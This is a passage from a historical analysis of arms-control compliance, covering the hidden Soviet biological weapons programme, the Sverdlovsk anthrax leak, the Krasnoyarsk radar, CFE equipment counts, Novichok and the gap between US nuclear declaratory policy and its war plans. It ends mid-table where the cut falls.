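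When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in February 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons. This was false, because its weapons programme dated from 1928 and had already produced several. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents.

### Who decided and who did the work

Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, recalled that in the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. The state turned against Lysenko's ideas only after 1964.

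Zilinskas credits two men with the revival. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s, wanted to save it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that the Party would not pay for ten medicines but would pay for one weapon, though Zilinskas admits this may be apocryphal. Nearly all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate.

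Danilevich told Hines that Brezhnev left military matters to the defence minister. Zilinskas infers from this that the General Staff made the real decision on biological weapons, with the Politburo's approval. No outsider has seen a record of the discussion.

The General Staff set up the 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed until 1985. It ran the military institutes and directed Biopreparat, which managed the research institutes and factories on the civilian side. Officially, Biopreparat belonged to the civilian microbiological industry. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) oversaw every Soviet weapons project from the construction of the plant to the finished weapon. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that the programme could not have existed without the VPK.

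The Soviet programme had eight sites if one counts only the main military and Biopreparat centres, and nearly 60 if one includes the test site, the supporting facilities, and the agricultural and academic institutes. The Defence Ministry had three main institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. CISSM lists five principal Biopreparat centres and 40 further facilities, including production units and reserve plants. The Ministry of Agriculture had five institutes that worked on weapons against livestock and crops, and four institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

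Staff numbers are less certain. Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, employed 4,200 people. The most commonly quoted figures for the whole programme, about 30,000 people in Biopreparat and 60,000 overall, come largely from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who also defected. These totals probably include many people who never worked on weapons, since the institutes and plants also did civilian work.

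By 1990, according to CISSM, only four people knew the whole programme: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Party. Senior VPK officials presumably did too. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not among the four, although he had to answer American questions about the programme.

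### Cover that matched the treaty

Biopreparat's cover worked partly because some of it was true. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, and Biopreparat looked like part of it. About 15 per cent of the institutes' work was civilian, which gave the staff something to tell the local population. Some factories were mobilisation plants, which would switch to making weapons if war approached, so a peacetime visitor might have seen only ordinary production.

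Officials also prepared two cover stories, called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian research. The closed legend, for staff who needed a better explanation, was that it worked on defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance, known as F, officially learned that the purpose was offensive. The treaty permits both civilian and defensive research, so an inspector who saw through the open legend would still have had to disprove the closed one, which is hard when the equipment is dual-use.

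At Vector, only 30 of the 4,200 staff held F clearance, so most potential defectors could have reported suspicions but not the programme's official purpose. Each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled its documents and communications. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and even papers for the Politburo referred to biological weapons as "special problems".

Despite the secrecy, people guessed what the work was for. Domaradskij said that only someone very young could have failed to understand it. Former Biopreparat scientists claim that nobody told them about the convention, which is self-serving but possible. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print Article I or Article II. Scientists at the military institutes did hear about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the United States was breaking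 it.

This arrangement also protected Soviet diplomacy. A diplomat without access to the programme could sincerely assure other governments that the Soviet Union was complying, so a rival would have learned very little from the diplomat's apparent honesty.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The city had one of the Defence Ministry's three biological institutes. American officials suspected an accident at the institute, but Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The Soviet explanation was possible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it from meat.

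The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that they were harming the convention and destroying détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. Between 1986 and 1988 General Pyotr Burgasov, who had once helped run the Soviet biological defence programme, presented the meat explanation in Geneva and the United States. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

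After the Soviet collapse, Meselson led the team that refuted the contaminated-meat explanation. The researchers interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked in early April 1979. In *Science* in 1994, they reported that most had been in a narrow zone running from the military institute to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind, so the team concluded that the institute had released anthrax into the air.

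The map showed that the official explanation was false. It could not show what the anthrax was for, since the convention allows a state to keep some for defensive work. People who had worked in the programme gave stronger evidence of its purpose. According to Zilinskas, the military closed the production plant shortly after the accident but continued the prohibited work at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat had a factory.

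Western governments had little other evidence at the time. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme as meagre and often of doubtful value in the 1970s, and only slightly better in the 1980s. In January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but it had no witness from inside the programme.

### A defector and a quiet protest

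Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, according to CISSM, or in March, according to Zilinskas. British and American officials questioned him for months. He could explain that the civilian organisation was doing offensive military work, which satellite images could not show.

They complained to Moscow privately on 15 May 1990, hoping to settle the matter without public discussion, partly because Gorbachev was already in political difficulty. The VPK and Biopreparat drafted the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

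Karpov's reaction suggests that parts of the Foreign Ministry no longer believed what the ministry was telling other governments. The ministry had clashed with the Defence Ministry over the subject that January and backed down. Zaikov then sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum on the programme. According to CISSM, the memorandum contained some false information and a claim that the United States was doing the same. Officials may have misled even Gorbachev, though not about whether the programme existed.

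Gorbachev told the Western governments that he did not know about any biological weapons and would find out, and later that the Soviet Union had none. He did know. The Politburo had been discussing them since November 1986, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons within 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout.

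The British government pressed harder than the American one. If the Soviet records are accurate, President George H. W. Bush kept telling Gorbachev that he was not sure the charges were true. Bush may have been being tactful, since the United States needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and other arms treaties, but his statements made it easier for the Soviet Union to keep up a false denial.

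### Visits, an admission and a second defector

In January 1991 American and British specialists became the first outsiders to inspect Biopreparat, visiting four of its institutes. The facilities seemed too large for the defensive work their hosts described. The hosts kept the visitors out of some areas and gave false explanations of what the visitors did see. The specialists left more suspicious, but without a confession.

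The Soviet side had insisted on visiting American sites in return, which Britain had opposed. Alibek joined the Soviet team that went to the United States in December 1991. He later wrote that seeing disused buildings there convinced him the American offensive programme had ended.

By then the Soviet Union was collapsing. The Americans gave their evidence to Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, and Boris Yeltsin received an honest report from one of his deputies. In early 1992 Yeltsin privately told the American and British governments that the Soviets had lied. He made this public under American pressure, and on 11 April he decreed an end to the programme. Yeltsin had led the Party in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and in May he said the military had caused it.

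Alibek defected that autumn, after the admission. His testimony mattered because he had held a higher post than Pasechnik and had previously run one of the largest production plants. Not all of it has proved accurate. He later claimed that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for one of its intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such system was ever completed or tested, and CISSM notes that Alibek had not mentioned it in his debriefings.

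### The Trilateral process

Another defector came forward in 1992, and the American and British governments pressed Russia for talks. In September the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that prohibited work had continued until March 1992. It also promised to give American and British experts access to its military biological sites.

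Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the Western governments believed about Biopreparat, but the military sites stayed closed. Russian negotiators demanded detailed rules and definitions before anyone could visit a military site, arguing that the lack of rules had led the Americans and British to make false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. The statement had promised reciprocal visits, so neither demand was unreasonable on its face. But the Defence Ministry and the VPK repeatedly reversed what Russian diplomats had agreed, and by 1996 Yeltsin was telling President Bill Clinton to stop raising the subject.

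It is unclear whether Yeltsin ever meant to open the military sites. He complained that his deputies could not find out what was happening, and early American compliance reports accepted that he wanted to end the programme. If so, the false Soviet declaration was replaced by a sincere Russian one that the armed forces did not carry out. CISSM, however, concludes that Yeltsin was either never serious or wholly incompetent. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, in charge of the commission that was to oversee the closure. He also promised to dismiss several of the officials responsible. He removed Kuntsevich in April 1994, but the others kept their posts. These appointments do not prove bad faith, but they were a signal that other governments could observe.

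The convention did not get inspectors either. Its members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Russian International Affairs Council says the United States cited national security and the commercial secrets of drug companies. In a statement carried by Embassy Life in April 2024, the Russian government accused the United States of blocking the protocol ever since.

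### What Moscow declared

In 1986 the convention's members agreed on confidence-building measures, under which each state submits a yearly report, which nobody checks, on its laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and other relevant activities. In 1991 they added a form on past biological weapons programmes to the report.

The Soviet returns under Gorbachev declared only a defensive programme. The military institutes did develop vaccines, so those preparing the returns could list real defensive work and leave out the rest. In 1992 Russia used the new form to acknowledge past offensive work. CISSM calls the result a débâcle, and the US State Department (2025) describes the acknowledgement as incomplete.

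Later returns added little. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" in the section on biological defence research. According to the State Department, it has never disclosed any of the Defence Ministry's biological sites or the testing there, nor provided evidence that it dismantled the programme it inherited. Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet work, so a scientist who corrected the official return could go to prison.

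Missing information is common under this system. The Russian International Affairs Council reports that 100 states, just over half the convention's members, submitted returns in 2026. Only a third of the returns were public, and about 36 per cent contained information on past research programmes. Submitting a return on time is also weak evidence of honesty. The State Department says that China has submitted one every year since 1989 without disclosing the offensive programme that American analysts believe it had.

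A false return can still help a rival because it puts a claim in writing. Foreign analysts already know where Russia's military institutes are and can watch them by satellite. When a return omits these institutes, analysts can see that it is incomplete, even if they cannot tell what is happening inside the buildings.

### Why break the treaty?

Soviet officials told their own scientists that the United States was cheating. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended KGB briefings on this theme, and CISSM reports that the briefers never presented evidence. Some officials may have believed the accusation because the United States had run a large programme until 1969 and its intelligence agencies had fed Moscow false hints that the work continued. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained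 that the tour was superficial.

There is less evidence that this belief drove the decision. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the American programme had closed, though they may not have passed this on. The Politburo papers that researchers have seen do not mention the American deception, and none of the former scientists had heard of it. Soviet leaders who seriously feared American cheating also had a reason to want inspections, yet their negotiators agreed to a treaty without them. This argument is not decisive, because Moscow disliked foreign inspectors in general. The claim certainly gave scientists in the programme a patriotic reason to take part and made doubters easier to answer.

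Institutional interest explains more of what happened. Ovchinnikov and his colleagues got modern laboratories, Smirnov kept his directorate, and the VPK gained a new branch of weapons work. The programme then grew for two decades, although its purpose remained vague. Many of the former scientists thought China was the target, and others have suggested the United States or Europe. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle the question. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone. CISSM raises the possibility that this was a procurement programme that had run out of control.

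The low risk of detection explains why the Soviet leadership let one institution break a treaty it was about to sign. The institution's desire for money does not, because many other Soviet institutions wanted money too. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among six reasons for the decision. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that Gromyko wanted the treaty for propaganda, and that the military did not object to signing because without international controls nobody would know whether the Soviet Union complied.

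The Politburo's discussion in 1986 supports Shevchenko's account. The Soviet leadership had kept its stockpiles for eleven years after the convention came into force, but the prospect of inspections under a different treaty led it to set a deadline for destroying them. Gorbachev's wider interest in disarmament may have contributed. The leaders still planned to remove the most incriminating evidence and keep the research, which they could more easily describe as defensive. Inspections in the 1970s would probably have made the programme smaller and harder to run, but might not have ended it.

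### The dispute today

The State Department concludes in its April 2025 compliance report that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the convention. It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. The main published evidence of recent activity is an expensive renovation of the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, which continued in 2024. The United States held no talks with Russia about this that year.

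This conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports. A renovated institute could serve defence as well as attack, and the State Department keeps some of its information classified. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious. They thought Russia might have kept parts of the programme, but also that the situation might be better than people feared, because nobody outside knew what the three military institutes had been doing since 1992. In a newspaper article that year, Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to carry out Putin's programme of work. Zilinskas considers this ominous, but an article about future weapons does not show that Russia was building any. The Soviet record justifies suspicion, and Russia's refusal to open the sites gives other states no reason to drop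 it.

Russia denies the charge and makes similar ones. In 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, the first such request by any country under the convention. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released documents on more than 120 foreign laboratories that had received American funding, over 40 of them in Ukraine. The head of Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops, Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, called the documents proof that Ukraine had broken the convention, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026). But the convention allows laboratories to study dangerous diseases, and American funding does not make that work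 a weapons programme.

Russia has also withdrawn the admission it signed in September 1992. Since Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, its official position has been that the Soviet Union only ever did defensive research.

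## Were promises about visible weapons and sites kept better?

Biopreparat stayed hidden so long partly because a fermenter looks the same whatever is growing in it. Other Soviet promises concerned things that foreigners could photograph or count, such as a radar building, tanks and stocks of chemical shells. Soviet officials broke or evaded some of these promises too, but the evidence was harder to hide, and the Soviet Union eventually took down the radar and agreed to destroy thousands of extra tanks and guns.

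### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, partly because large radars take years to build. A government that saw one going up in the wrong place would have years to respond before a nationwide missile defence was ready. In July 1988, Colin Powell sent Reagan a memorandum enclosing a staff paper, which reported that legal and policy experts across the American government agreed on this reading (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

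In July 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report based on overhead photographs, put it about 760 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. By comparing it with similar radars, the analysts estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. By that estimate, the United States took at least two years to find a visible violation, a building designed to stand 86 metres high, in a country its satellites watched constantly.

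The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal under the treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars. Its location and orientation alone did not settle whether it was legal. But as Reagan (1987) pointed out in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, a large radar in that position could legally do only two things, track objects in space or monitor compliance with arms agreements. American analysts could then check whether the building suited either job.

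It was much better suited to a third job, early warning. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of the known Soviet early-warning radars. The Soviet radars that the analysts took to be mainly satellite trackers had several antennas at angles from 20 to 80 degrees, which together covered the sky. The Abalakovo radar also faced exactly the sector that the existing warning radars did not cover. A designer who wanted to track satellites would have had little reason to build it that way. The direction the radar faced was also harder to change than what officials said about it.

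The cover story was partly true, as Biopreparat's was. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, says that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space, because Soviet planners also gave that task to their early-warning radars. But it was the same type as two previous early-warning radars, and the government had approved it in September 1979 as part of the same network. According to Podvig, Soviet officials hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar.

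At least one official admitted the problem in private. Vitaly Katayev was the Central Committee official whose papers CISSM used in its account of the biological programme, where his name is spelled Kataev. In a reference note dated 24 December 1986, he conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because the antenna faced inward to cover missiles coming from the north-east (Katayev, 1986). He added that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about space and disputed them.

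### What the radar was for

American officials agreed that the radar broke the treaty, but not on why the Soviet Union had built it. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported a debate inside the administration. The Pentagon stressed that such radars were the foundation of any nationwide missile defence. Robert Gates of the CIA told a senator that some analysts thought this one was poorly suited to that role because a large fixed building is easy to attack. Twenty senators later argued that the radar's location suggested it would direct interceptors, because the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning and was near many Soviet missile bases.

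The senators had a point about the lost warning time, but the antenna angle weakens their case. The radars that managed the defence of Moscow leaned back at 25 degrees, and the one meant to guide its interceptors at 30. The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged that the Abalakovo radar was for early warning, and the 1979 plan that Podvig describes supports this. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in coverage were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike, so the gap was not very dangerous. The Soviet Union seems to have broken a major treaty for a modest improvement in its warning system.

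Reagan was therefore right about the violation, but his wider suspicion had less support. He told Congress that the radar and other activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. The radar's position was poor evidence of such a plan, since a warning radar in the same place would also have broken the treaty.

### Nine Americans at Krasnoyarsk

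In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a photograph from a Swedish commercial company that gave the public evidence of the radar's location independent of the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), the photograph appeared to confirm the American charge.

That September the Soviet government let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists spend four hours at the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they brought home about 1,000 photographs, more than two hours of videotape and some samples of concrete. They thought the building was shoddy and at least two years from completion, and they found no sign that its walls could withstand a nuclear blast. They concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to serve in a missile defence and did not violate the treaty "at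 this time".

The visitors had collected good evidence, but it didn't address whether an early-warning radar stood 760 km inside the border, which was the question that mattered. Weak concrete was only a reason to doubt that the radar would direct a battle during a nuclear war. The delegation could argue that the treaty banned deploying such a radar and that this one was unfinished, but a rule meant to give years of warning would be of little use if it applied only once the radar worked. The State Department replied that the visit had changed nothing.

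In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev told US Secretary of State George Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Reagan's report noted that only interior work remained, so it would be hard to tell whether the builders had stopped. Satellites had shown the radar's location and direction, but they could not show whether work continued inside.

### How the Soviet government gave way

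A month later six senior officials, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), advised the Soviet leadership in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* to trade the radar for concessions. They accused the United States of breaking the same article with radars in Greenland and Britain, and proposed that both sides mothball the disputed sites and drop their complaints. As a last resort, they suggested, the Soviet Union might dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if neither country used its right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

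Washington refused to trade. It could have declared a "material breach", which would have entitled it to suspend parts of the treaty, but the July 1988 staff paper reported that no agency had proposed doing so. Some advisers feared that a declaration followed by no action would look weak. The option papers instead made a new treaty on strategic weapons conditional on a solution. By then the dispute was also about pride. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the Americans were determined to make the Soviets admit a major violation and the Soviets were just as determined not to.

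Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. Much of that delay was bargaining rather than a search for the facts. Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the advice to hold dismantling in reserve.

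The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of dismantling in May 1990, nearly seven years after the radar was discovered. Dismantling was slow to start, but the radar never went into service.

### Tanks that moved and tanks that changed owner

On 19 November 1990, 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks there, for example, and its members had to destroy or convert the surplus. They also had to declare what each unit held and let inspectors check these declarations.

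The Soviet Union had reduced its surplus before signing by moving equipment to Asia. *The CFE Treaty*, a congressional committee's text, says tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles went into storage east of the Urals. American officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but more than half of these had left Europe. According to the committee, the Soviet Union moved the equipment partly because Gorbachev was cutting his forces and had agreed to withdraw troops from Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, but also because the Soviet military wanted to save it from destruction.

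None of this was illegal, since the treaty did not cover Asia and nobody had yet signed it. But it weakened the deal NATO thought it was getting, because stored tanks, unlike destroyed ones, could be brought back. An analyst watching the tanks leave could not have told which were part of a peaceful withdrawal and which the generals were trying to save.

The second dispute concerned equipment that had stayed in Europe. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union did not count over 6,000 items against the treaty's limits in the data it supplied at signature. The items belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence, internal security troops and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. Some had recently belonged to ordinary army units. The talks had excluded naval forces, and Soviet negotiators argued that equipment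 held by naval units was therefore exempt. The other signatories replied that a tank within the treaty's area counted regardless of which force held it.

Satellites could help count these tanks but not settle whether they belonged in the total. Soviet diplomats also reported that many support units no longer held any equipment covered by the treaty. This change on paper helped reduce the number of Soviet units open to inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

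The Soviet Union then corrected its data and accepted that DOSAAF's equipment and the internal security troops' tanks and artillery counted, but it still left out almost 5,500 items. The United States and several other countries delayed ratification. On 14 June 1991 the two sides settled both disputes through Soviet statements in Vienna. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow accepted ceilings on the disputed forces in Europe. In the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), it promised to destroy or convert some of the equipment beyond the Urals by the end of 1995.

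| Soviet commitment of June 1991 | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Ceiling for naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Ceiling for Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – |
| Minimum to destroy or convert beyond the Urals | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The ceilings add up to 5,439 items, almost exactly the number that the Soviet Union had refused to count. Moscow could therefore keep these units as they were, but it could not use them to keep any more tanks out of the count. It also saved face, because it described the ceilings as obligations outside the treaty and did not have to concede that the treaty covered the navy.

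The 14,500 items in the last row are less than a third of the equipment the Soviet Union had moved east. The Soviet government said it would gradually use the stored equipment to replace worn-out weapons and supplement units in the eastern Soviet Union. It also promised to tell the other signatories where the equipment was and how much each site held on 1 July 1991. This information may have been almost as useful as the destruction, because analysts who know what a depot should contain can look for signs that tanks are leaving.

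### The shells at Shikhany

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit to having chemical weapons until 1987. In April Gorbachev announced that it had stopped making them. In October the army invited foreign diplomats, experts and journalists to Shikhany, a military site on the Volga, and showed them 19 types of chemical munition. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the chemical troops, said that the visitors had seen every Soviet agent and every munition except minor variants. In December the government said it held no more than 50,000 tonnes of agent, and in 1989 it agreed with the United States to exchange data and visits.

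Russia let inspectors verify the destruction of the chemical weapons it declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out routine inspections and verifies that members destroy their stocks. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors confirmed in 2017 that it had destroyed all of it.

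The Soviet Union had been developing new nerve agents at the same time, now known as Novichok. In September 1992 two chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the state institute in Moscow where Mirzayanov had worked had developed a new nerve agent more potent than those in the arsenal. They said the work had continued after Gorbachev said production had stopped. By Mirzayanov's account, the state secretly awarded a Lenin Prize for this work in 1991. One of the winners was General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin later chose to oversee the closure of the biological programme.

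Mirzayanov was an unusually well-placed witness because his last job at the institute was to check whether foreign intelligence services could detect traces of its work in the air and water outside. The Russian authorities then arrested him for revealing state secrets, which supports his account, since the charge would make little sense if he had invented the programme. They dropped the charge in 1994.

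It is less clear that the officials at Shikhany lied. Gorbachev had renounced production, and no treaty yet banned research, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of chemical weapons. If the new agents had not entered service, Pikalov could have shown everything in the arsenal and still left visitors with a false idea of the programme. This defence is weaker if the institute was making the agents in more than test quantities. It also does not apply after 1997, when Russia had a duty to declare its past programme and left the new agents out. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using one of them to poison a former spy in Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but Russia denied ever having had such a programme.

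The two policies were compatible because the state valued the old stockpile and the new research for different reasons. The stockpile was large, ageing and expensive to guard, and Western governments already knew about it. Giving it up could secure an agreement that also disarmed the United States. The research needed only some laboratories, a test site and a few chemists, and it preserved the option of building a better arsenal later. The display may also have protected the research by keeping foreign experts occupied with the 19 munitions they had just seen. It could have had that effect without any plan to deceive them, and the published evidence does not establish that there was one.

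The Shikhany display did not reassure American officials. Two months later, Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was still expanding its chemical warfare capabilities, contrary to its public claims. Mirzayanov's disclosures support him on research, but they do not show that the stockpile was growing. Neither the display nor Reagan's warning was a fully accurate guide to the whole programme.

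### What inspectors can count

Soviet officials did not keep promises about visible weapons and sites much better than promises about hidden ones. They approved the radar knowing that they would need a cover story, and they moved the tanks while still negotiating. Visibility made more difference afterwards, because foreign governments could state exactly what was wrong, demand a specific remedy and watch for it. They could see whether workers were taking the radar down, and inspectors could count destroyed tanks and empty chemical stores.

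Counting works best on objects that stay in place and fit an agreed definition. NATO could learn little from a count of the tanks once the Soviet Union had moved them outside the treaty area or transferred them to the navy. Observers could tell that the radar was in a forbidden place, but not whether Soviet planners wanted a missile defence. At Shikhany, the visitors could count munitions but had no way to assess what chemists in Moscow had learned.

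Early inspections to check that states were not building nuclear weapons had a similar weakness. Baker found that they concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version, but few states are known to have tested it with a serious violation, and any undetected violation would be missing from the record.

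The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon, but many routine declarations and inspections depend on lists of named chemicals. Member states added the Novichok agents to those lists only in 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov and Fyodorov published their article.

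## Did Western declarations match practice, and did Moscow believe them?

The United States, like the Soviet Union, gave a poor picture of its weapons policy. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told Congress and the public for years that the test of American nuclear forces was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after it had struck first. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, he called this "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept". Many people took him to mean that the United States would answer an attack by firing its missiles at Soviet cities. But throughout those years the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan, gave priority to Soviet military forces and included options for striking before the Soviet Union did.

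### Where the numbers came from

McNamara had started from nearly the opposite position. At Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, he said the main American objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its population. Leitenberg's *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985) quotes the strategist Desmond Ball on why McNamara retreated from this policy. Critics objected that aiming at missiles makes most sense for the side that fires first, since a silo is empty once its missile has been launched. European allies feared that removing the threat to Soviet cities would weaken deterrence. Ball thought the defence budget mattered most, because the Air Force was using the policy to justify almost unlimited requests. In an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled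 that Air Force commanders wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles and that McNamara kept asking him what the upper limit was.

*A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) traces assured destruction to a September 1963 conversation between McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. McNamara wanted a force that could kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he changed this to 25 per cent of the population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industry. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would be enough. The standard later became 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

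The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises calculations by McNamara's staff. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. A second hundred would raise these figures only to 21 and 72 per cent, and further warheads would add less still. McNamara seems to have set his standard for assured destruction near the point where more weapons stopped being worth the money. It didn't rest on any knowledge of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie" and said it was mainly a device for fending off the Air Force.

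Njolstad separates acquisition policy, the criteria a government uses to decide which weapons to buy, from both declaratory and employment policy. Assured destruction began as acquisition policy. Under the 1964 memorandum, once the United States had enough weapons for assured destruction, McNamara would approve more only if they would reduce the damage to the country in a war. One way to do that was to destroy Soviet missiles and bombers before they took off.

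### What the war plan contained

In June 1964 the Joint Chiefs' staff reviewed the guidance for the SIOP. The National Security Archive (2018), which obtained the review, reports that the plan had two options for pre-emption and three for retaliation. The planners' first priority was to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, and they wanted a 95 per cent chance of destroying the most important targets. They called attacks on cities and industry a "secondary concern" and included them in only one of the retaliatory options. According to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the plan adopted in 1962 aimed only 18 per cent of its weapons at cities and industry, and McNamara never revised it to match assured destruction.

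*To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives approximate figures for the five options as they stood in 1971, under Nixon. By then three of them were pre-emptive.

| Option in 1971 | Main targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
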